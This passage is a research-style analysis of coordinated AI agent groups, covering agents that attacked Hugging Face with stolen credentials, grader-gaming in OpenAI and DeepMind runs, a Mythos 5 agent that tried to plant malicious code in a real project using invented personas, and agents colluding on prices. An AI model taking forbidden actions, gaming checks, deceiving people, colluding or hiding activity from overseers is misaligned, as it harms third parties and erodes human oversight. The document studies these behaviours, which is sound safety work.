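OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the grader. In METR's analysis, understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and getting solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely and found the two motives often hard to tell apart, so the two accounts may differ mainly in emphasis.

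Assignments influenced at most a quarter of these agents. Copies of one model that face the same obstacle tend to favour the same idea, as in Anthropic's game experiment. Hundreds of agents with the same problem learned about the same opportunity from the board, so the attack could spread without anyone giving orders.

Seeing others take part may also have weakened the agents' objections. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this but reasoned that its task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

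Agents in the group sometimes restrained each other. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher through a hacked system and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person, and the first agent complied. Judging by its name, the second agent was 38148c, which had found the way into Hugging Face the same week.

No agent alerted a human. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting problems was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few took their concerns to the board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

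This evidence can't show that the board made the agents less scrupulous, because nobody knows what they would have done alone. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same stolen credentials, with and without messages from other agents already using those credentials.

### Could the agents have done this alone?

METR judges that the group reached milestones that agents of similar ability working alone probably could not have reached, even if they were very long-lived. Its examples include the reports on the grader and shared tools that agents developed over several days. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports a comparison run in which the agents had the same tasks and budgets but could not communicate. METR acknowledges that it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were.

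The grading experiments support METR's judgement even without a comparison run. An agent that ends its run to learn how grading works can't use what it learns, so the result has to be read by another agent or by a later run of the same agent, as in the banking experiment. The experiments therefore required something that outlasted the run, such as a file that later runs could read, but they didn't require a group of agents working at the same time.

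The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that working as a group helped, because each discovery built on an earlier one. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. About a day later 38148c found some, and by the next morning it could extract data. About eleven hours after that, another agent managed to run commands. As in the three-step example, no agent had to carry out every step. But 38148c took two of the main steps itself, and with more time it might have managed the rest.

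Different agents also made some of the same discoveries separately. At least three seem to have found one of the group's most popular techniques before the agent whose version caught on. One of them stopped running seconds after it succeeded. The other two apparently never published code that others could easily use, whereas the later agent did. If the reconstructed times are right, an agent could make this discovery alone, and the board mattered because it let many others use it.

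The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, which were far too long to read. They spent about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

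The group also wasted a lot of effort. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts". Of the 5,855 files that the investigators identified, 1,366 appear to be incomplete or corrupted. Agents also announced patterns in the restarts that turned out not to exist. Based on one of these, they persuaded volunteers to hurry their experiments before a wave of restarts, which didn't come when predicted.

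By 13 July the group had not found a general way past the grader it imagined. It is unknown whether the agents raised their scores, because the investigators didn't examine their final submissions, and many agents probably stopped before submitting anything. An agent could have passed by submitting a calculated flag, and the agent that first proposed the grading experiment seems to have concluded that this would probably work. Others warned newcomers not to look at their calculated flags, so some may have missed an easy pass. If so, the coordination gain in test scores could be below 1, even though the group did damage that its members might not have managed alone.

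### Why the agents went so far

The agents may have had no legitimate way to complete many of the test's tasks. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved, despite many attempts. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If so, OpenAI's models must have passed at least 70 of those impossible tasks in some other way.

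OpenAI also gave some of the agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. It found that agents with more tokens were more likely to join the board. An agent that runs for longer has more chances to discover the board, so this doesn't necessarily mean that longer reasoning makes a model less careful. But the research model's training had encouraged it to keep going, and an agent that won't give up on an impossible task has little left to try except cheating.

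The same training had encouraged collaboration, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over from the official messaging tool to improvised channels. Its review of one training run behind the research model gives this some support. Unauthorised communication stayed at roughly the same rate throughout the run, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI also found that over one of the model's training runs, though not necessarily the same one, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were supposed to leave alone. Training rewarded them when this led to a right answer. Because the model's training encouraged both collaboration and probing, these findings can't separate the effect of the collaboration training from that of the rewards for cheating.

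OpenAI staff had seen some of this behaviour before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using the board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand how significant the communication was.

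OpenAI also ran the test without the filters and instructions that surround its public products, to measure the models' full hacking ability. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that its production set-up can cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It gives this result once for ChatGPT and once for its programming tool Codex, but doesn't report the underlying rates or say how typical the reduction is.

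A 100-fold reduction for one agent may also be a much smaller reduction for a group. Suppose that each of 1,200 independent agents has a 1% chance of breaking into a system and posting the means of access on a board. At least one will almost certainly do so. If each agent's chance falls to 0.01%, the chance that at least one does so is still about 11%, only a ninefold reduction. The production set-up might also make the other agents less willing to use what they find on the board. OpenAI could find out by testing the set-up on agents that can communicate.

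## Coordinated agents in an espionage campaign and a UK government test

Nobody directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but ten months earlier, people had set up a group of AI agents to spy on companies and governments, chosen its targets and approved its main steps. In a UK government test in late July 2026, agents again found one another's work without being told to. Together, the two cases give some idea of what human direction adds to a group of agents that attacks computer systems.

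### People chose the targets and Claude divided the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code to break into computer networks and steal data. They targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

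The operators built software in which Claude, as the orchestrator, broke each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to Claude subagents. The subagents surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Dividing the work hid its purpose from the agents that did it and, for a while, from Anthropic.

Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs. The code the operators wrote themselves mainly connected these tools to Claude and tracked progress. Their contribution was therefore largely coordination, which fits the idea of an enabling capability.

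People made the most important decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and decided which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one person could supervise about 20 to 30 intrusions at once, provided the agents' reports were reliable.

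Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. However, an attacker could automate some of the checking, such as testing passwords.

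### The share of the work done by AI

The most prominent figure in Anthropic's account is that AI did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work. The account also puts the human share at 10% to 20% of "total effort", which sounds broader because it could include choosing targets and building the software. In the two examples above, the operators' time was only about 3% to 5% of the total, if the shorter reviews went with the shorter tasks. These figures can all be right only if at least one of them measures something different.

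Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests. At the peak, the operators' software sent thousands of requests, several per second, far too fast for a person typing commands. However, Anthropic could see only how the operators used Claude, so its records would not show any attacks they planned, software they wrote or results they checked without it. The estimate is good evidence that Claude did most of the hands-on work it was involved in, but weaker evidence about the whole campaign.

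Outsiders can check little of this. Security companies normally publish technical traces of an attack, such as network addresses, so that others can search their own logs for them. Anthropic's account includes no such traces, names no victims and doesn't explain why Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic calls the campaign the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, from the research firm Forrester, is more reserved. It describes the use of AI as much more sophisticated than the AI-assisted malware in a recent Google report, but says only that it "borders on being agentic".

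### Separate test runs that shared an account

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) a test of 25 to 28 July 2026 in which agents tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI did not intend to create a group of agents. Seven models made 122 attempts, or runs, and the agent in each run worked in a sandbox. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

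AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody monitored the agents in real time, and their instructions didn't forbid them to deceive people on the internet. In some runs, the prompt wrongly ruled out the intended solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task. Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. The conditions are a weaker explanation for why agents in different runs began to cooperate, which the task didn't require.

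The cooperation started when a Mythos 5 agent created an account on GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories, and put an access key for the account on a public page. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent leaked the key so that other agents could use it. Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, instead describes the leak as part of the agent's own arrangements for controlling its attack. AISI says one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files.

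Later agents found the key and took over the account. They used one of its repositories as a message board, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. Some assumed they had found a competitor, while others recognised another copy of themselves. Pignati describes a file in which one agent set out rules for sharing the account. Agents were not to use up the account's request allowance or overwrite the common task file without waiting, and were to post any solutions for "future" agents. The rules resemble the holds that OpenAI's agents placed on shared resources earlier that month.

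A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also recovered the key and, according to Chaos Labs, used the account in its own attempt, which failed. One developer's model thus found what another developer's model had left behind, without researchers passing it on, which they did in the banking experiment.

The agents ran in separate sandboxes but could all reach the same public website, so the runs weren't isolated from each other. The accounts and files remained after the runs were stopped, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them. Until then, anyone who found the key could have used the account or posted false instructions to the agents.

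### What sharing does to a test

Shared solutions can make a model look far more capable than it is. Suppose an agent working alone has a 5% chance of solving a challenge, and 40 agents attempt it one after another. If the agents are isolated, two succeed on average. If the first to succeed posts the solution and every later agent copies it, the average rises to about 23. An evaluator who assumed the runs were independent would then estimate the model's success rate at nearly 60%.

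The same problem affects comparisons between models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that Mythos 5's 17 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2 are counts, not rates, and that the two models may not have faced matching conditions. AISI gives enough detail to work out a rate per run. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%), which means that Mythos 5's came from 9 of its 43 (21%). Chance would rarely produce so large a difference if the runs were independent, but they were not, because a key leaked in one run gave agents in others an opportunity they would not otherwise have had.

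### One agent posing as several people

A single Mythos 5 agent took the most serious action in the test. It mistook two unrelated software developers for part of the exercise and, according to The Hacker News, spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people who vouched for the code and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

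Anderson describes this episode as agents coordinating while they pressured a maintainer. According to AISI, a single agent applied the pressure, and its apparent supporters were accounts it controlled. An outside observer could easily have mistaken these accounts for a group. The episode is better evidence of an agent refusing to stop than of agents coordinating.

Later experiments support this reading, because continuing one agent's transcript was usually enough for Mythos 5 to begin the attack. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point in its transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

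The agent's memory may have made matters worse. According to Pignati, AISI's technical report warns that the summaries long-running agents rely on can turn a suspicion that someone is real into certainty that the person is part of the simulation. If that happened, the agent would have kept treating its mistake as fact.

Faulty summaries can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models produced similar results.

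### Assigned and self-organised groups

The two cases differ in almost everything that might affect how a group works:

| | GTG-1002 | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| How the group formed | People built it | Agents found another agent's account |
| What agents shared | Findings, through software that tracked the attack | An account, files and messages |
| Who assigned roles | People designed the system, and Claude handed out jobs | Nobody |
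| What lasted | Notes, and access to victims' networks | Accounts and files on GitHub |
| Who checked the agents' claims | The operators | Nobody during the runs |

Human operators made the espionage group more focused and could catch its mistakes. They could discard a false password before relying on it, whereas nobody told the Mythos 5 agent that it had the wrong target. Human direction also slowed the campaign, because agents had to wait for approval at each major step. A group that organises itself avoids that delay but can put a lot of work into a false idea.

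Neither case gives much evidence about whether agents specialise unprompted. In the espionage campaign, the subagents did different jobs because the orchestrator assigned them. In AISI's test, the agents coordinated by making rules for sharing an account, but those rules didn't divide up the work. The recruiters and coordinators in the Hugging Face attack are much better evidence of agents taking on roles without being assigned them.

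The evidence on persistence is stronger. Anthropic says that Claude kept track of the campaign over several days and automatically wrote files on its progress, so operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to a colleague. The operators also appear to have passed their access to victims' networks to other teams. This continued access is persistence in the security engineers' sense, and banning the operators' Claude accounts would not have ended it. What lasted in AISI's test was less valuable, but no human had to pass it on.

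Neither case shows how much the agents gained by coordinating, because nobody ran isolated agents with the same budget for comparison. In the espionage campaign, Claude kept a separate record for each target, and Anthropic describes no case in which a finding about one target helped with another. Thirty unconnected agents, each with good notes and one target, might therefore have done as well. The operators' software may have mattered mostly because it let a few people manage many attacks.

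In AISI's test, comparing runs where agents found the shared account with runs where they didn't would be misleading, because agents that searched the internet more widely were more likely to find the account and probably also more likely to go beyond the task for other reasons. A fairer experiment would replay each run in a simulated copy of the internet from just before the agent found the key, with the key present in half of the replays and missing from the rest. Any difference in what the agents then achieved, beyond what chance would explain, would come from the work another agent had left behind.

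## Groups of agents working on mathematics

Mathematics is a natural place to check whether results from software carry over, because the two fields share features that help groups of agents. Mathematicians can break a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that different people or agents can prove separately. They can also write a proof as code in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. An agent can then build on another agent's lemma without having to trust that agent. A reliable checker would therefore prevent most of the damage that false reports did in the three-step example.

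The resemblance is limited, because the agents that ported Bun had existing files to divide up and tests to guide them. Agents working on an open conjecture have no list of lemmas to divide up, and they may be unable to tell whether a week of work has brought a proof any closer.

### A cheat that spread through a library

On 3 September 2026, six Google DeepMind researchers published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They gave 71 conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked for proofs in Lean. Each agent had its own computing environment and a mathematical persona. The agents could communicate through a public message board, direct messages and a shared knowledge library.

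Whenever the grading program accepted a proof, the system copied the file to the library for everyone to study and closed that conjecture to the other agents. The prompt forbade cheating on penalty of zero credit, but only the grader enforced this.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 of the conjectures. Then an agent called prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw in the grader that let unproved conjectures pass as proved. Less than half an hour later, the group had used the flaw to get the remaining 34 marked as solved.

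Prover-theta's false proofs went into the library like any others. Agents who looked there for good techniques found them, worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. The Indian Express reports that agents also passed it on in direct messages. The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Response | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Cheated and dismissed the rule | 9 |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5 |
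| Opposed the cheating | 24 |
| Never noticed it | 62 |

The five agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without consequences. One concluded that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents also had fewer and fewer conjectures to work on, because each false proof closed one.

The loss of all 34 conjectures is weak evidence of how far the cheat spread, because prover-theta could have claimed them all alone, given enough time. The number of agents that cheated, 14, is a better measure, but some of them may have found the flaw independently, just as several agents in the Hugging Face attack separately discovered the same technique. To find out how much the library contributed, the researchers would have to run the agents with the same faulty grader but no library, and count how many cheated.

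### Why the warnings came too late

The agents that opposed the cheating did so without being told to. One, prover-beta, audited the library, found that some of the proofs were empty and told three other agents. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a test file but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Other agents boycotted the exercise, proposed repairs to the grader, or demanded that the organisers reopen the conjectures and take credit away from the cheats.

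The library made both the cheating and the audits possible. An agent that opened a false proof could learn the trick or notice that the proof proved nothing. The researchers conclude that cutting off communication would have removed the audits without preventing the cheating.

But the false proofs entered the library automatically with the grader's approval, whereas a warning was just one agent's claim until somebody checked it. Complaints to the organisers went to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run. The 24 objectors outnumbered the 14 cheats, yet they saved none of the conjectures. A warning can also spread the fault it describes, because if it includes enough detail for others to confirm the fault, they can usually copy it too.

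A second checker that examined each proof before it entered the library might have stopped the spread. The researchers think such repairs aren't enough, because agents would find new flaws faster than people could fix them. They recommend letting agents help make the rules, with penalties that increase for repeated offences, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. Such rules could give the objectors some power, but the experiment didn't test them.

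### The case for monitored channels

The researchers also argue that developers should give agents "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored communication channels", because agents without permitted channels will set up hidden ones. OpenAI's agents improvised message boards, which partly supports this, but OpenAI attributes the habit to their practice with its official messaging tool. A permitted channel might make agents more likely to seek out others. The DeepMind study can't settle the matter because it had no comparison group without permitted channels.

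More encouragingly, some of DeepMind's agents used their feedback address to complain, whereas no agent in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human. The two cases involved different models and tasks, but providing such an address takes little effort, so developers still have good reason to do it. However, one DeepMind agent guessed that the organisers were testing whether agents would cheat, and agents that suspect this may object more readily than they would in ordinary work. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a freak result unlikely, but agents in those runs may also have suspected a test.

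Monitoring a channel is also harder than opening one. Anderson warns that many techniques for monitoring single agents won't simply extend to groups. In the DeepMind run, a human monitor would have had less than half an hour to notice the false proofs and stop the grader. Larger groups write far more than people can read. The OpenAI agents that worked on a famous problem in fluid mechanics that September sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours, or more than eight a second.

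### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a blow-up. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

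OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force. The work began on 1 September, when OpenAI assigned agents running on an unreleased model to every open Millennium problem and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another.

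The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Two are solved by proving that the fluid stays smooth, and two by proving that it can blow up. OpenAI gave the two sides to separate groups of agents and encouraged groups to try different approaches. This is a sensible precaution because copies of one model tend to favour the same idea.

In about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used its programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. Metz (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, reports that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between the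 teams. People therefore did some of the coordinating, as they had in the port of Bun.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its proof 88 hours after the first agents started. During the project, OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model, so their intermediate results remained after the model that began the work had been replaced.

OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work, so the case adds little evidence about specialisation. It reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, which works out to about one message for every 48,000 tokens. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, each would have sent an average of about three messages an hour.

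### Did the group need to be so large?

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. About $6.5 million of that would be for Navier–Stokes, though the unreleased model OpenAI used may cost more or less to run.

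OpenAI's Noam Brown has no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents. According to Understanding AI, he thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI has not tested this because of the expense. He attributes less than 10% of the success to the multi-agent approach and most of the rest to the power of the model.

Toby Ord estimates that λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter, is between 0.5 and 0.7, which means that a group ten times as large works three to five times as fast. At that rate, a group of 1,000 agents would have needed about 12 to 18 days to do what the larger group did in under four, at a third to half of the cost. This is only a rough guide, because Ord made his estimate for a different model, but it fits Brown's view that the large group mostly saved time.

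Saving time may have mattered to OpenAI, which started the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the problems. The rumours turned out to be about work on the Euler equations by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster later asked whether OpenAI had used drafts the pair had kept in Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw them. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. If the model had learned from their drafts, the agents would deserve less credit.

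OpenAI reports no run in which the agents worked independently. Comparing the group with a single agent would be impractical, since one agent working at the same pace would need up to a century to write 130 billion tokens. Running ten thousand agents that couldn't communicate would be a feasible baseline, but would cost about as much as the original project. Repeating the Euler problem with 100 independent agents would be cheaper.

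### What Lean has verified

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof. After the other agents had finished, GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version in 17 hours. By OpenAI's account, Lean confirmed the result only at the end, so the agents must have relied largely on their own judgement of one another's arguments for most of the project.

Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the exact statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement expresses the real problem. They also can't assume that the Lean proof follows the same argument as a paper published with it.

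*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) demonstrates this with the simple theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked it to write the argument in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original proof was sound.

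Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives, which measure how quickly it changes. The paper's bound on derivatives up to order *m* requires information about another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The corresponding Lean result requires order *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and it rests on a different calculation. A later bound on the fluid's pressure also differs from its Lean counterpart in form and proof. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

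Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong. The result therefore has strong support, but people still need to check the written argument, which is slow work. The day after the announcement, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it.

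The Clay institute has said that the problem has "apparently been settled" and that its review will be "deliberately unhurried". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the institute's rules require a solution to spend two years in print and gain general acceptance among mathematicians, so formal recognition can't come before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

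Reviewers may increasingly check only the statement of a result. In October, OpenAI announced a result on another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Checking only the statement lets people use results from a group of agents whose reasoning nobody has followed, but it does not show an overseer how the agents worked together or whether they broke any rules.

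### Google's AI co-mathematician

Google built a much smaller group with assigned roles, described in *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026). A project coordinator agrees on goals with a human mathematician, then creates a workstream for each goal, with its own coordinator. These coordinators hand jobs to agents that search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents write to a shared file system, which also records failed approaches so that later agents needn't repeat them.

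Other agents review the work. A coding agent can't declare a program finished until the program passes its tests and a reviewer accepts it. Every reviewer must approve a written report, and the reviewers remember earlier rounds of review. If a workstream can't satisfy them, its coordinator can escalate the problem, and the system warns the user.

In May 2026 the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. This was a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind most of the agents, had scored 19% on its own. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself so that Google's developers couldn't see them.

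Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel workstreams, the compulsory reviews and the tools, but they didn't test the system with any of these removed. The co-mathematician also had up to 48 hours per problem, better tools and no token limit, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in Epoch's standard set-up, with a programming tool and a fixed token limit. A fair test would give a single agent the same tools, time and tokens, then add the reviewers and the workstreams one at a time.

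Three problems from a separate internal test suggest that tools explain part of the gain. On one, the system did well because it could develop and test a substantial program. On another, it looked up the exact wording of published theorems. A single agent with the same tools could have done either. On the third, reviewers caught several logical errors similar to ones the models made when working alone, which is better evidence that the roles contributed to the gain.

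The clearest example of one agent helping another comes from Marc Lackenby, a mathematician who tried the system on an open question about finite groups, which are algebraic descriptions of symmetry. The system created one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it, much as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem. One coordinator had settled for a modest result when a reviewer spotted a method that might prove the whole claim, and the coordinator pursued that instead. Another reviewer's objection showed Lackenby a gap in the resulting argument. He knew how to fill it, and the system wrote up the complete proof.

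Reviews by other agents can also fail. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent with a flawed argument sometimes kept revising it until the reviewers could no longer see the flaw. In other cases the agents never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round. The co-mathematician writes informal proofs, so Lean can't check them for such errors. A formal checker would reject a flawed proof however persuasive it sounded, unless the checker had a flaw like the one in DeepMind's grader.

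### From proofs to laboratory experiments

These projects show that groups of agents can divide up mathematical work, build on one another's results and keep them for later use. It is unclear how much coordination improved the results, because none of the projects has an independent baseline with the same budget. The projects also cover work that suits groups unusually well. Anthropic says that simple groups of agents are already useful for problems that naturally split into parallel parts, but that agents still struggle to treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals.

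Checking matters for transfer to other fields because it lets a group make many attempts without building on the bad ones. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* makes this point about Lean, which can reject thousands of flawed arguments and keep only those that pass. In laboratory science, the check is an experiment, which may need days or weeks, scarce equipment and somebody to run it.

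Suppose each attempt in the three-step example were a two-week experiment. A group of 45 agents could still finish in about six weeks if the laboratory could run 45 experiments at once. If it could run only three at a time, the work would take about 22 weeks on average, and a single agent planning three experiments at a time would do as well. The other 44 agents would help only if they improved the choice of experiments, perhaps by reading more of the literature or criticising one another's plans. Until the results came in, though, the group would depend on the kind of informal review that sometimes failed in Google's system.

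Zheng and colleagues mention that researchers now test AI systems in other sciences with laboratory experiments, but they do not measure what coordination adds there. The evidence from mathematics therefore gives little direct support to Hammond and colleagues' example of several AI tools together designing dangerous chemicals. Such a group would have to make and test its compounds, which a proof checker cannot do.

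## Groups of agents in markets and joint decisions

In a market, a seller's profit depends on its rivals' prices, and a committee can decide well only if its members share what they know. Tests in these settings show how agents coordinate when no program, such as a proof checker, can check their decisions. Sometimes the coordination itself is harmful, for example when sellers agree to keep prices high.

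### Why sellers should undercut one another

The Bertrand model in economics describes sellers of identical goods who compete only on price. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers with equal prices share the sales. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 for an item, and buyers want 120 items per round. If all three charge 15, each sells 40 items and makes a profit of 200. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 sells all 120 and makes 598.80. The others can then undercut it, so prices should fall to barely above 10, leaving little profit.

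Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more than cheating. If the rivals respond to a price cut by charging 10 from then on, the seller that cheated makes 598.80 once and nothing afterwards. It would have made 600 by charging 15 for three rounds. With eight sellers, each makes only 75 per round, so cooperating takes eight rounds to earn more than cheating once. In theory, larger groups should therefore find it harder to collude.

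Anthropic ran a pricing game of this kind with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Dividing up the niches would have been a harmful kind of specialisation, because sellers that keep to different products have no reason to undercut each other.

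Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The board served as a shared store of information, so an overseer who read only the agents' private messages would have missed this coordination.

Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers in full competition also end up with the same price, just above cost. A price that stays well above cost would be the evidence of collusion, but Anthropic doesn't publish the prices. It also doesn't break down the results by number of sellers, so the prediction about larger groups remains untested. An experimenter could learn more by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching whether the others punish it and later return to the old price.

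### When the same choice hurts everyone

Agents didn't always find the highest-scoring arrangement. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone betrays than if everyone cooperates. Anthropic had agents play a repeated version in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic attributes both this mutual betrayal and the collusion to the tendency of similar agents to act alike, which it also saw in its game experiment.

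Agents faced a similar dilemma in Anthropic's job-queue test, where the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests in one run. The agents wrote background programs that each requested a place about 30 times a second, so ten such programs could send 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours.

The ratio probably exaggerates the damage, because many of the requests must have been repeats for the same jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have handled if the agents had taken turns. Still, the agents would all have gained if they had all sent fewer requests, but one that held back alone would just have made room for the others. Sellers can see from a price list who has broken an agreement, which may be why they found it easier to cooperate. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the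 agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.

### Vending machines and broken promises

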